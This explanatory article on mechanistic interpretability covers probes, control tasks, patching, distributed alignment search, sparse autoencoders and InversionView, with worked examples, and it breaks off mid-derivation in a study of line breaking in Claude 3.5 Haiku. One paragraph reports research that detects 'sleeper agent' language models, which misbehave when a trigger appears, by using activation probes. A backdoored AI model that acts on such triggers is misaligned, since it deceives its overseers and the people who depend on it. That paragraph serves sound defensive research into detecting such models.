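# Tracing computations inside neural networks by decoding hidden activations

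## What it means to trace a computation through decoded activity

Tracing a computation through decoded activity means working out what a trained neural network does to a quantity between input and output. A researcher first finds how the network's internal activity stores the quantity, for example the number of characters so far in a line of text. The researcher then recovers the quantity from the activity at several successive points and infers from these values what the network did in between. If the values are 12, 17 and 23 as the network processes a five-character word and then a six-character word, the network seems to be adding word lengths to a running total.

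The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by their internal workings. Concluding that a network adds because its decoded values were 12, 17 and 23 requires four assumptions, any of which can be false.

### Layers, activations and variables

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers from the previous set, using weights that training has fixed. The values of a layer's units for a given input are its activations. Together they form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per unit, often thousands. A site is a place where a researcher reads activations, which can be a layer, a position in a text or image, or a time step.

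Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both add their output to the stream. After two layers the stream therefore holds a plain sum, following the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field:

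h₂ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂

Here h₀ is the token's vector before the first layer. Layers only add to the stream, so whatever an early layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention module has several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at others, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at the query's position. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information, while MLPs often transform it.

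A variable is a quantity that takes different values on different inputs and that the network may represent. Its encoding is the rule that maps those values to patterns of activation at a site. In the simplest encoding, the value x appears as x times a fixed direction, so a larger x moves the activation vector further along that direction. Other encodings need several directions, which together span a subspace. A decoder, or probe, is a function that a researcher fits on examples with known values to recover the value from the activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, usually plus a constant. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio (2017) as an influential early use of the word "probe". It distinguishes three things that a successful probe might show: that information is present, that a linear decoder can extract it, and how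 complex a decoder is needed to extract it.

Probing only lets researchers observe a network's activity. To learn what depends on that activity, they also interfere with it. In ablation, they remove or block part of the activity and see how behaviour changes. In patching, they replace part of the activity on one input with the corresponding part from another input and see what happens to the output.

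### Two steps from neuroscience

Pitkow and Angelaki (2017), in *How the Brain Might Work*, divided the brain's handling of information into encoding, recoding and decoding. Encoding relates stimuli to patterns of neural activity, recoding transforms those patterns into other patterns, and decoding uses the activity to generate actions. (The last term is a trap for readers who come from interpretability, where the decoder is the researcher's instrument and not a part of the network.)

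Their proposed experiment starts from a model of an animal's behaviour, which estimates, at each moment, what the animal believes about a hidden quantity, such as the orientation of a mug's handle. The experimenter finds the patterns of neural activity that encode these estimates, then keeps the encoding fixed, follows the encoded values through time, and checks whether they change as the behavioural model predicts.

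Pitkow and Angelaki followed variables rather than individual neurons because different machinery can carry out the same transformation. A population can square a signal directly or sum many units that respond only above evenly spaced thresholds, and both have the same effect on the encoded variable. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) sort claims about computation by the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, using a cash register as the example. At the first level, the register adds. At the second, it holds decimal digits and carries to the next column when a sum reaches ten. At the third, it consists of gears or silicon. A finding from decoded activity belongs at the second level, that of representation and algorithm.

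The main warning also comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) wrote in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that "decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation." The brain turns a stimulus into activity, while a decoder recovers the stimulus from the activity, so the decoder cannot serve as a model of what the brain did. A linear decoder also cannot capture the nonlinear steps that most need explaining. If it succeeds, though, it shows that the activity contains the information in a form that a downstream neuron could read with a weighted sum.

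The two-step method is meant to address this warning by collecting more than one product. The values before and after a section of the network are both products, and the process between them must turn the first into the second. The method works only if enough products together determine the process.

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared a network's parameters to the instructions of a compiled program and its activations to the contents of memory. A programmer with a debugger can stop a program at any line and print the value of a variable x, because the compiler kept a record of where x is stored and in what format. A neural network has no such record, so someone has to work out how to divide the activations into variables and what each variable means.

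Olah also pointed out that a line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are, yet x and y ultimately get their meaning from the operations that use them. The two-step method deals with this circularity by interpreting the variable first and then the operation. If the researcher misinterprets the variable, or the network uses it differently than the researcher supposed, the mistake carries over into the second step.

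### The method as an argument

Set out in full, the inference has four premises:

1. **Encoding assumption.** The researcher has chosen the right variable X and found its encoding at some site.
2. **Use assumption.** Later parts of the network read the encoding that the decoder reads.
3. **Stability assumption.** The encoding is the same at every site and in every context where the researcher applies the decoder.
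4. **Operation assumption.** The decoded values, taken together, fit only one operation O.

The conclusion is that the network performs operation O on variable X.

A network that seems to track the number of characters in a line may instead track the number of tokens or the line's printed width. Both rise with the number of characters, so a decoder trained on ordinary text would recover the character count fairly well from either, and the researcher would have named the wrong variable.

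The network may encode the count without using it, and decide where to break the line by some other cue. Pitkow and Angelaki argued that, in animals, it does not matter that neurons encode information, or even transform it in the right way, if that information never guides an action. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes the information that an artificial network represents from the information that its later computations use.

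The stability assumption can fail unnoticed. A linear decoder returns a number for any vector, so if the direction that represented the count in layer 5 represents something else in layer 20, the decoder will still produce a plausible-looking series of counts.

The network could produce the values 12, 17, 23 either by adding each word's length to a stored total or by recounting the whole line at every word.

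Patching can separate these last two accounts. Suppose a researcher replaces the encoding of 17 with the encoding of 40, taken from another line, just before the six-character word. A network that adds to a stored total should arrive at 46, whereas one that counts afresh should still arrive at 23. Hu and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, in which the researcher first states the supposed operation and then derives which later quantities should change and which should not. An ablation without such a prediction can show that a component matters, but it establishes less, because the same damage may be compatible with several accounts of what the component does, and the rest of the network may partly compensate for the loss. The patching test is also limited, because reading off the 46 requires a decoder, which again relies on the stability assumption.

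### A toy example

A small example shows why that assumption is hard to avoid. Layer 1 of a network holds x·u and layer 2 holds 2x·v, where u and v are unit vectors. Suppose for now that the network has doubled x. Can a researcher who sees only the activations find this out?

One option is to fit a decoder at layer 1 and keep it fixed. This decoder measures how far the activation vector extends along u, so it outputs x at layer 1 and 2x·cos θ at layer 2, where θ is the angle between u and v. The other option is to retrain the decoder at layer 2, again with the known input values x as its targets.

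| Direction v | Fixed decoder at layer 2 | Retrained decoder at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to u | 2x | x |
| At 60° to u | x | x |
| Orthogonal to u | 0 | x |
| Opposite to u | −2x | x |

The fixed decoder gives the right answer only when v equals u. When v is orthogonal to u, the decoder reads zero, which suggests that the network has erased x, even though x is present at twice its former size. The 60° case is worse in practice because the decoder reads x at both layers, so the researcher sees no sign of a problem and concludes that layer 2 did not change the value.

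In a transformer, a similar error can arise even when u and v are orthogonal, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If layer 2 writes 2x·v and nothing cancels the earlier x·u, the stream contains both. A fixed decoder on u then correctly reads x but misses the 2x along v.

The retrained decoder reads x in every row. Fitting gives it the weights v/2, which turn 2x back into x, so its output doesn't show the doubling. If the researcher had trained it to predict 2x or 7x, it would have output that instead, because fitting matches the output to the labels. A linear decoder with a constant term can also undo any other rescaling or shift, and a flexible nonlinear decoder can undo a logarithm or the squaring of a positive number. Decoding therefore reveals only operations that destroy information. For example, if layer 2 kept only whether x is even, no decoder could recover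 x, and the accuracy would drop.

A retrained decoder recovers the input value wherever the information survives, so its output does not show which operation the network performed. A fixed decoder can show the operation, but only if the encoding is stable. More data or a better fit will not make a retrained decoder show the operation, since even a perfect one would still output the original value after the network had doubled it.

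The same pattern appears in real networks. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared probes fitted separately to a language model before and after reinforcement learning. The probes remained predictive even at layers where their learned direction had rotated, so their accuracy alone would not have revealed the rotation. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) points out that a single fixed probe captures only part of a concept's path through a model's layers if the concept's direction changes substantially with depth.

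Neuroscientists turned the contrast between the two kinds of decoder into a test called temporal generalisation, in which they train a decoder on activity at one moment and try it on all the others. If the decoder fails at other moments, the format of the information has probably changed, although *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* adds that the noise in the recordings must be stable. The test also works on artificial networks. In the deep network of *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy*, decoders trained on early activity worked only at nearby moments.

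A researcher could avoid carrying a decoder from layer 1 to layer 2 by training one at layer 2, on inputs for which the network only holds x, and then applying it to inputs for which the network operates on x. This requires an independent reason to believe that the network does nothing to x on the training inputs. It also replaces the assumption that both layers encode x the same way with the assumption that layer 2 encodes x the same way for both sets of inputs.

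### Did the value double, or the scale?

Even in the favourable case, where v equals u, the activations can be described in two ways. Layer 1 holds x·u, layer 2 holds 2x·u, and the fixed decoder outputs 2x at layer 2. Either the encoding stayed the same and the value doubled, or the value is still x and layer 2 uses two units of length for each unit of value, where layer 1 used one. Both descriptions imply the same activations on every input, so decoding can't distinguish them.

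They differ in how later layers read the activity. Suppose layer 3 checks whether x exceeds a second variable, y, which is encoded at one unit of length per unit of value, and the input has x = 3 and y = 5. If layer 3 takes the activity along u at full strength, it compares 6 with 5 and the answer is yes, so the doubling changed what the network did. If layer 3 gives that activity half weight, it compares 3 with 5 and the answer is no, so the factor of two was a change of units that layer 3 undid.

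Kriegeskorte and Douglas include this dependence in their definition of representation. They say a pattern of activity represents something if it serves to convey information about it to downstream regions, which use that information to produce successful behaviour. On that view, the value at a site depends partly on the regions that use it, and the operation assumption requires the use assumption.

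Changes of scale are common in transformers, because most of them normalise the residual stream before each module. Barez and colleagues describe this normalisation as roughly a linear adjustment with a single rescaling factor for a given input. If everything in the stream doubled along with x, the normalisation would cancel the doubling, and the next module would receive the same input as before.

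Even after looking at the readers, we can describe the same computation in more than one way, since comparing 2x with y is the same as comparing x with y/2. Vasudeva Raju, Li and colleagues (2023) met the general form of this problem in *Inferring Inference*, where they tried to recover an algorithm from simulated neural recordings. Suppose x is now a list of values and the matrix R embeds them in the activity, so that the activity is Rx. For any invertible matrix A, the values Ax with the embedding RA⁻¹ produce the same activity. The data therefore determine the values only up to an invertible linear map, and narrowing them down takes a further assumption, such as that the true values lie between known bounds.

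When encodings can be nonlinear, the choice of which variables to decode also affects which operation a researcher reports. As Vasudeva Raju and colleagues note, a network can combine independent pieces of evidence by multiplying probabilities or by adding their logarithms. A researcher who decodes probabilities will report multiplication and one who decodes log-probabilities will report addition, even though both can be describing the same activations.

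## How the encoding of a variable is found

The tracing argument starts from an encoding, but training a network doesn't produce a list of its encodings, so researchers have to search for them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. In concept-based interpretability, a researcher proposes a variable the network might use and looks for activity that corresponds to it. In reverse engineering, the researcher first breaks the network into parts and then tries to work out what each part does.

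The concept-based approach is more direct, but it can only find variables that researchers have thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The transformer used a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. A search for the carried digits used in school arithmetic would have targeted the wrong variable.

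### Fitting a linear decoder

The simplest concept-based tool is the linear probe. The researcher runs the network on many inputs with known values xᵢ, records the activation vector hᵢ at one site, and finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (xᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes this ridge regression. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in the training examples. When the variable is a category, such as a part of speech, researchers use logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum per category and converts the sums into probabilities.

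The score has to come from inputs that the researcher left out of the fit. For categories it is usually accuracy, and for numbers it is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̂ᵢ is the decoded value and x̄ the mean. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the mean scores 0.

A held-out score is stronger evidence when the held-out inputs differ more from the training inputs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of a decoder that tells one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It would work on new recordings of the same two photographs even in the retina, where any two images produce different activity. To support a claim about the categories, the decoder must also work on other cats and dogs. Likewise, a probe for line length should be tested on texts that were not used to train it, not just on new positions in the training texts.

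A linear probe works only if a weighted sum of the activations can recover the variable. It also needs labels, so the researcher must choose the variable in advance. For example, a researcher who labels the squares of an Othello board "black" and "white" is not testing whether the network encodes them as "mine" and "yours".

### The decoder's weights are not the encoding

The direction in which the network stores x can differ from w. For example, suppose a network has two units, where unit 1 holds x + n, unit 2 holds only n, and n is unrelated to x. In a brain recording n would be noise, but in an artificial network it is more likely to be another variable stored in the same unit as x.

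| x | n | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 gives x exactly, so an unpenalised linear decoder has the weights (1, −1). Unit 2 alone carries no information about x, but its weight is as large as unit 1's because subtracting it cancels n. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the same effect in brain scans and cite Haufe and colleagues (2014) for the mathematics.

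The weights (1, −1) are a filter, which specifies how to extract x. The encoding is a pattern, which specifies how the activity changes when x changes. Here the pattern is (1, 0), as the averages show: the mean activation is (1, 0) when x is 1 and (3, 0) when x is 3. A researcher can also compute the pattern a from the filter:

a = Cw / Var(x̂)

C is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, its rows are (5, 4) and (4, 4), so Cw is (1, 0), and the decoded values have variance 1. The filter and the pattern point the same way in special cases, such as when the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

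Interventions go wrong if they use the filter instead of the pattern. To raise x by one without changing n, a researcher should add the pattern (1, 0) to the activations. Adding the filter (1, −1) raises the decoded value by two and lowers n by one.

The distinction also complicates the stability assumption. Suppose a later layer leaves unit 1 unchanged and sets unit 2 to zero. The pattern for x is still (1, 0), but the old decoder now returns x + n. A fixed decoder therefore works only if the encodings of x and of whatever it cancels are both stable.

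Small weights can also mislead. If two units carry the same information, a penalty that favours few non-zero weights may give one of them a weight of zero. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend interpreting a decoder's accuracy but not its weights.

### Going from values to activations

Researchers can estimate the pattern directly by averaging. For each value of the variable, they average the activations over all inputs on which the variable has that value. They then subtract the overall mean from each average and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the averages vary along them. If the first two or three directions account for nearly all the variation, they span the variable's subspace.

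When a variable has only two values, the difference between their mean activations gives a single direction. Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used this method on "sleeper agents", language models that misbehave when a trigger appears in the input. They took the difference between mean activations for contrasting prompts, such as the same question about doing something dangerous answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Projecting activations onto this direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance, although the contrasting prompts contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the two groups of activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. A high score therefore doesn't show that this particular direction is the encoding.

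Averaging presupposes that everything else averages out. If long lines in the sample tend to come late in their documents, the averages for long lines will also contain the effect of position in the document. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, deal with several variables together by fitting

h = Ae + ε

The vector e has a one for the value that each variable takes and zeros elsewhere. Each column of A is the pattern for one value of one variable, and the residual ε contains whatever a sum of these patterns can't express. With a single variable, this fit reproduces the averages μ(v).

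Cagnetta and Acevedo applied this method to a transformer trained on artificial sentences, in which a tree of hidden variables generates the tokens in pairs. They fitted patterns for all 63 variables in the tree, including the 32 tokens. In the first layer, the activity at every second position encoded the parent of the latest pair of tokens. In the second layer, the activity at every fourth position encoded the grandparent of the latest four tokens. Layers 3 and 4 matched the levels of the tree less cleanly.

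Averages can also reveal a curved encoding, such as researchers have found for the number of characters in a line. For a variable that wraps around, like the last digit of a number, the averages may lie on a circle:

μ(x) ≈ c + a cos(2πx/T) + b sin(2πx/T)

T is the period, c is the centre, and a and b are perpendicular vectors of equal length. Adding a term d·x, with d perpendicular to the plane of the circle, turns the circle into a helix, which turns once every T steps while moving steadily along d.

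If the digits 0 to 9 lie evenly around a circle, the best linear probe for the digit reaches an R² of only about 0.63, even though the angle identifies every digit exactly. The researcher should instead fit one probe to the cosine of the angle and another to the sine, then compute the angle from both.

This requires choosing the right period, and each added wave makes the formula more flexible. With ten digits, waves of periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2 can reproduce any ten averages. The fit is evidence of a circle or helix only if a few waves suffice and the fitted curve predicts averages left out of the fit.

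### Controls for the probe

A decoder can score well because of computation it does itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently powerful decoder with enough data can learn any task from it.

The most basic control is to fit the same decoder to the raw inputs. For example, the number of characters so far is the sum of each token's count times its length, so linear regression on token counts recovers it perfectly without any network. Decoding it perfectly from a layer's activations at some position would show that information from earlier tokens has reached that position, but not that the network has learned to count characters.

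Another control is to probe a network with the same architecture and random weights. An untrained layer can make a variable decodable for two reasons. With enough units, random weights almost always send different inputs to different activations, so the layer loses little. Its nonlinear units can also make a variable easier to read than it was in the input. Whether two bits p and q differ is not a weighted sum of p and q. But a unit that computes max(0, p + q − 1) supplies what is missing, because

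p + q − 2·max(0, p + q − 1)

is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Almost any random unit of this type that is active for some of the four inputs and silent for others would do, with different weights in the readout. A wide random layer contains many such units.

Hewitt and Liang observed the effect in ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. A linear probe on its second layer identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's basic word vectors. The gap was larger for grammatical dependencies between words, where the probes reached 84.5% and 79.9% respectively.

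Their own control keeps the trained network and changes the labels. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 parts of speech, and the word kept its tag wherever it occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

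| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on the real task and more than 20 on the meaningless one. Shrinking it to ten hidden units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Training on fewer sentences and penalizing large weights also made some probes more selective, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not do so reliably.

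Selectivity also changed the comparison with the untrained network. The linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words in the trained layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best model for the task only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe, and found that accuracy dropped substantially on a random network. The control score therefore also depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the activations. Selectivity is still useful for detecting a probe that can learn almost anything, but it doesn't cleanly separate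 the probe's contribution from the network's.

Some controls test for a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which of a language model's hidden states lead to success. Because success rates differ between positions in the text, a probe could do well just by inferring the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

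A difference-of-means direction has no probe size to restrict, so *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares such directions with both random directions and directions computed from random labels.

A restricted decoder, such as a linear probe, can miss an encoding. *Refit the Probe* (2026) checked for this by repeating an analysis with a small nonlinear probe. The nonlinear probe recovered nothing extra where the linear one had done poorly, and it was generally less accurate, so the restriction to linear decoding didn't explain the poor results.

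### Swapping activity between inputs

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for an encoding by its effect on the output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, begin with a proposed algorithm that has named intermediate variables. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and transfer part of the source's activity into the base:

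h_new = R⁻¹[P R h_source + (I − P) R h_base]

The matrix R rotates the source and base activation vectors. P keeps the source coordinates that supposedly hold the variable, I − P keeps the remaining base coordinates, and R⁻¹ rotates the combined vector back to give h_new. The network then continues from h_new, and its output should match what the algorithm would produce if the variable took its value from the source and everything else came from the base. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match. Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's.

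Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for a rotation with a two-unit network that computes "p and q". The hidden units hold the input pair (p, q) rotated by 20°, and the network answers "true" if the two hidden values sum to more than 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives hidden values (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Replacing p in the base with its source value should make the answer "true".

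If the researcher swaps unit 1, the hidden values become (0.60, 0.94). These sum to 1.54 and the answer stays false, so unit 1 does not hold p. If the researcher first undoes the rotation, the coordinates are p and q. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28). These values sum to 1.88 and the answer becomes true, so the network does have a separate encoding of p, spread over both units.

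In the original method, the researcher also has to find how many coordinates the variable occupies. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this manual search with a learned mask. The rotated space can include a leftover part for activity that doesn't affect behaviour, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains.

DAS partly tests whether the network uses the variable while searching for its encoding, because a subspace that never influences the output can't produce the predicted changes. However, it requires a hypothesis about the entire algorithm, whereas a probe needs only labels. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". DAS must also be restricted to rotations, since an unrestricted map could fit the network to practically any algorithm.

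Even with perfect accuracy, a subspace can be labeled as the wrong variable. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved in every swap like the variable "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". But this subspace could be split into two parts, each encoding the identity of one word, so it held the information needed to compute the relation but not yet the relation itself.

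A second network decided whether (w = x) = (y = z), and DAS again reached 100% accuracy. This time the encoding of w = x could not be split into encodings of w and x. Only the second network had computed the proposed variable at that site, and accuracy alone would not have been enough to tell the two networks apart.

### Searching without a chosen variable

Sparse autoencoders find candidate encodings without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector h as a list z of mostly zero coefficients and then rebuilds h from it. The standard version minimises the average over many activations of

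‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h)

E is the encoder and D is the decoder, which here means the part that rebuilds the activations. The first term makes the rebuilding more accurate, and the second shrinks the coefficients, many of them to zero. Each coefficient belongs to one feature with its own direction, and the dictionary usually contains several times more features than h has dimensions. The method assumes that the activations are sums of a few directions from a large set.

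The researcher still has to match features to variables, usually by looking at the inputs that activate each feature most. One variable may correspond to several features, or to none that is reliable. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S. It can fail to activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of the S feature's direction. They also report that often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. When the variable is already known, they consider probes and DAS more direct.

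InversionView leaves the choice of variable until after the researcher has seen what an activation has in common across inputs. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, start with the activation z that one input produces at a site and look for all the inputs that produce nearly the same activation:

{x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

Here x is a whole input, f(x) is its activation at the site, D is a measure of distance, and ε is a threshold. The activation encodes what these inputs have in common. It has lost, or encodes only weakly, any information that varies freely among them.

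There are usually too many possible inputs to check, so Huang and colleagues trained a second language model to generate inputs from an activation. They then ran these inputs through the original network and measured the distances to remove any that didn't belong in the set. But if the generator misses some kinds of input entirely, the activation will seem to encode more than it does.

In 2024, Huang and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer that had four attention heads per layer and answered 98.01% of three-digit addition test sums correctly. They examined its activity at the equals sign, where it predicts the first digit of the answer. For one head in the first layer, all the inputs with matching activity had 6 and 8 as their hundreds digits, in either order, while the other digits varied. Three heads together supplied the hundreds digits, and the fourth supplied the tens digits,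 which determine whether there is a carry.

The network did not reliably carry from the ones column through to the hundreds digit. In 362 + 439, for example, the tens digits add up to nine and the carry from the ones makes ten, so the answer begins with 8, not 7. Huang and colleagues found that this failure accounted for all of the network's mistakes. To confirm the routes they had inferred, they patched in activity from sums with different hundreds or tens digits. The attention heads that affected the answer were the ones on those routes.

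The researchers also asked whether the network stored two digits separately or only their sum. In one example, the activation distinguished 2 and 5 from other pairs that add up to seven. But when the digits added up to nine, pairs such as 7 and 2 or 6 and 3 could become interchangeable, leaving only the sum. A probe trained to predict the sum would have missed this difference, because it could have succeeded in both cases by adding the digits when they were stored separately.

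The threshold ε is a weak point because Huang and colleagues varied it and chose a value at which they could read coherent concepts from the samples, which leaves room for judgement. Their distance measure also treats all directions alike, so a small but consistent change in activity can fall below the threshold. In a separate letter-counting network, inputs with three and four occurrences of the target letter looked nearly the same before an MLP and clearly different after it, though a linear probe might have recovered the count at both sites. The largest model Huang and colleagues studied had 1.5 billion parameters.

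### What a successful search establishes

If a probe predicts the number of characters in a line almost perfectly on new texts, the count can be recovered from the activations the probe uses, for texts like those in the test. If the probe also does much better than the same probe on an untrained network or the raw inputs, training helped to produce the form in which the count can be recovered.

The score doesn't test the use or stability assumptions. It only partly tests the encoding assumption, because the probe may be decoding the number of tokens instead of the number of characters. To rule that out, the researcher needs lines with the same number of characters but different numbers of tokens.

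## Inferring the operation: worked cases in language models

Suppose a researcher has good decoders for the number of characters in a line after each of two successive words. To infer what the network does between them, the researcher runs it on many texts, decodes the count n after the first word and n′ after the second, and fits a function that predicts n′ from n and the length ℓ of the second word:

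n′ = αn + βℓ + γ

If the network adds word lengths to a total, α and β should be near 1 and γ near 0. The researcher then checks whether the same function predicts n′ on new texts, and whether intervening on n changes n′ as the function implies.

A good fit on ordinary text is weak evidence that the network keeps a running count, because a network that recounts the line at every word would satisfy the same equation. Cases where the decoded count is wrong are more informative. If a network with a running count holds 13 after twelve characters, it should reach 18 after a five-character word, whereas a network that recounts the line would not necessarily repeat the error. This test can still mislead, because one unusual word could cause the same error in both counts. An intervention avoids that problem because the researcher chooses which value to change.

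### Estimating the variables and the rule together

Vasudeva Raju and colleagues merge the two steps of the method. Their framework, Inferring Inference, assumes that neural activity encodes a small number of hidden quantities, that only some pairs of these quantities influence each other, and that every such influence follows the same rule. In the version they tested, quantity i changes from one time step to the next according to

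xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − λ)·xᵢ(t) + λ·σ(Σⱼ M(xᵢ, xⱼ, Jᵢⱼ) + vᵢ(t))

plus a little noise. M is the shared rule, Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between i and j, and vᵢ is the input from outside. The function σ squeezes its argument into the range from 0 to 1, and λ sets how quickly the quantities change. The method searches for the encoding, the connection strengths and the coefficients of M that together make the recorded activity most probable. Sharing one simple rule keeps the problem solvable. If the rule could be arbitrarily complicated, a wrong set of connections could still reproduce the recordings.

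The researchers tested the method on a simulated brain, a recurrent network with 500 recorded units trained to run a known algorithm on ten quantities. They fitted models with different numbers of quantities, and the model with ten best predicted held-out activity. The method also recovered the values of the quantities and their encoding. The connection strengths and the rule were wrong at first, even though the model fitted the activity very well, because errors in one can compensate for errors in the other. For example, doubling every connection strength J has no effect if the coefficients of terms in J shrink by half and those of terms in J² by three quarters. Pruning unnecessary terms from the rule brought both close to their true values.

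The choice of inputs also mattered, because weak inputs kept the quantities in a narrow range where different rules look alike, and very strong inputs overwhelmed the quantities' influence on each other. With only 100 recordings of 15 time steps each, models with a shared rule predicted new activity substantially better than a generic neural network did. With plentiful data, the generic network also fitted well, so a good prediction doesn't confirm that the recorded system follows a shared rule.

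In this simulation, the researchers could check their result against the true algorithm, and the activity encoded the ten quantities linearly because they had trained it to. Nobody has a list of the true variables of a large language model, so studies of language models have relied more on reading the weights and on interventions.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

In text of fixed width, a word moves to the next line if it doesn't fit on the current one. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. The model receives only a list of tokens, so it has to work out the number of characters in the current line, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word. In the paper's main example, the line width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs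 ten more, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should predict a newline.

Their first attempt, with probes and patching, made little progress because the encoding assumption failed. They had not yet learned to distinguish the line width from the character count, they did not expect the model to encode the width only at newline tokens, and they were looking for encodings along a single direction. A dictionary of ten million sparse features, which requires no labels, helped them make progress. Some features were active only within a certain stretch of the line, such as from 35 to 55 characters, and they found ten that together tracked the character count.

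Once they knew which variable to look for, they wrapped a collection of prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters and fitted a linear probe for the character count. The probe reached an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. Despite this good linear fit, when they averaged the layer-2 residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisted curve, which they call a manifold, rather than a straight line. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance of the averages, and in the first three the curve resembles a helix. The encoding is also somewhat noisy, since probes trained to pick the exact count were typically off by about five characters.

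Gurnee and colleagues argue that a straight line would be a poor way for the model to represent the counts. To keep 150 counts distinguishable along one direction, the vectors for large counts would have to be very long, and the normalisation before each module would then shrink the differences between counts. On a curve, vectors of similar length can point in different directions.

Several attention heads build this curve together. In layer 0, a head reads the embeddings, the fixed vectors with which tokens enter the network. For the first few tokens of a line, it attends only to the preceding newline, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The balance between attention to the newline and to recent tokens indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. The head's output corresponds to that number times the average token length, about four characters, adjusted if the attended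 tokens are unusually long or short. Different heads switch over at different points, so the sum of their outputs is more precise than any single output. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

The heads in layer 0 must estimate the character count afresh at every token, because the embeddings contain no running total. The heads in layer 1 do much the same and also use layer 0's estimates. Gurnee and colleagues established this from the attention patterns and weights, which also show that the model estimates the character count by starting from a rough token count and correcting it. The decoded counts alone could suggest instead that the model adds each word's length to a running total.

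#### Comparing the count with the line width

To find out how much room is left, the model compares the count with the line width, which newline tokens encode on a similar curve. The comparison happens in an attention head, where a query from the current token meets a key from the newline. Suppose for simplicity that the curves are circles, with count i at the angle ωi and width k at the angle ωk. The dot product of the two vectors is then

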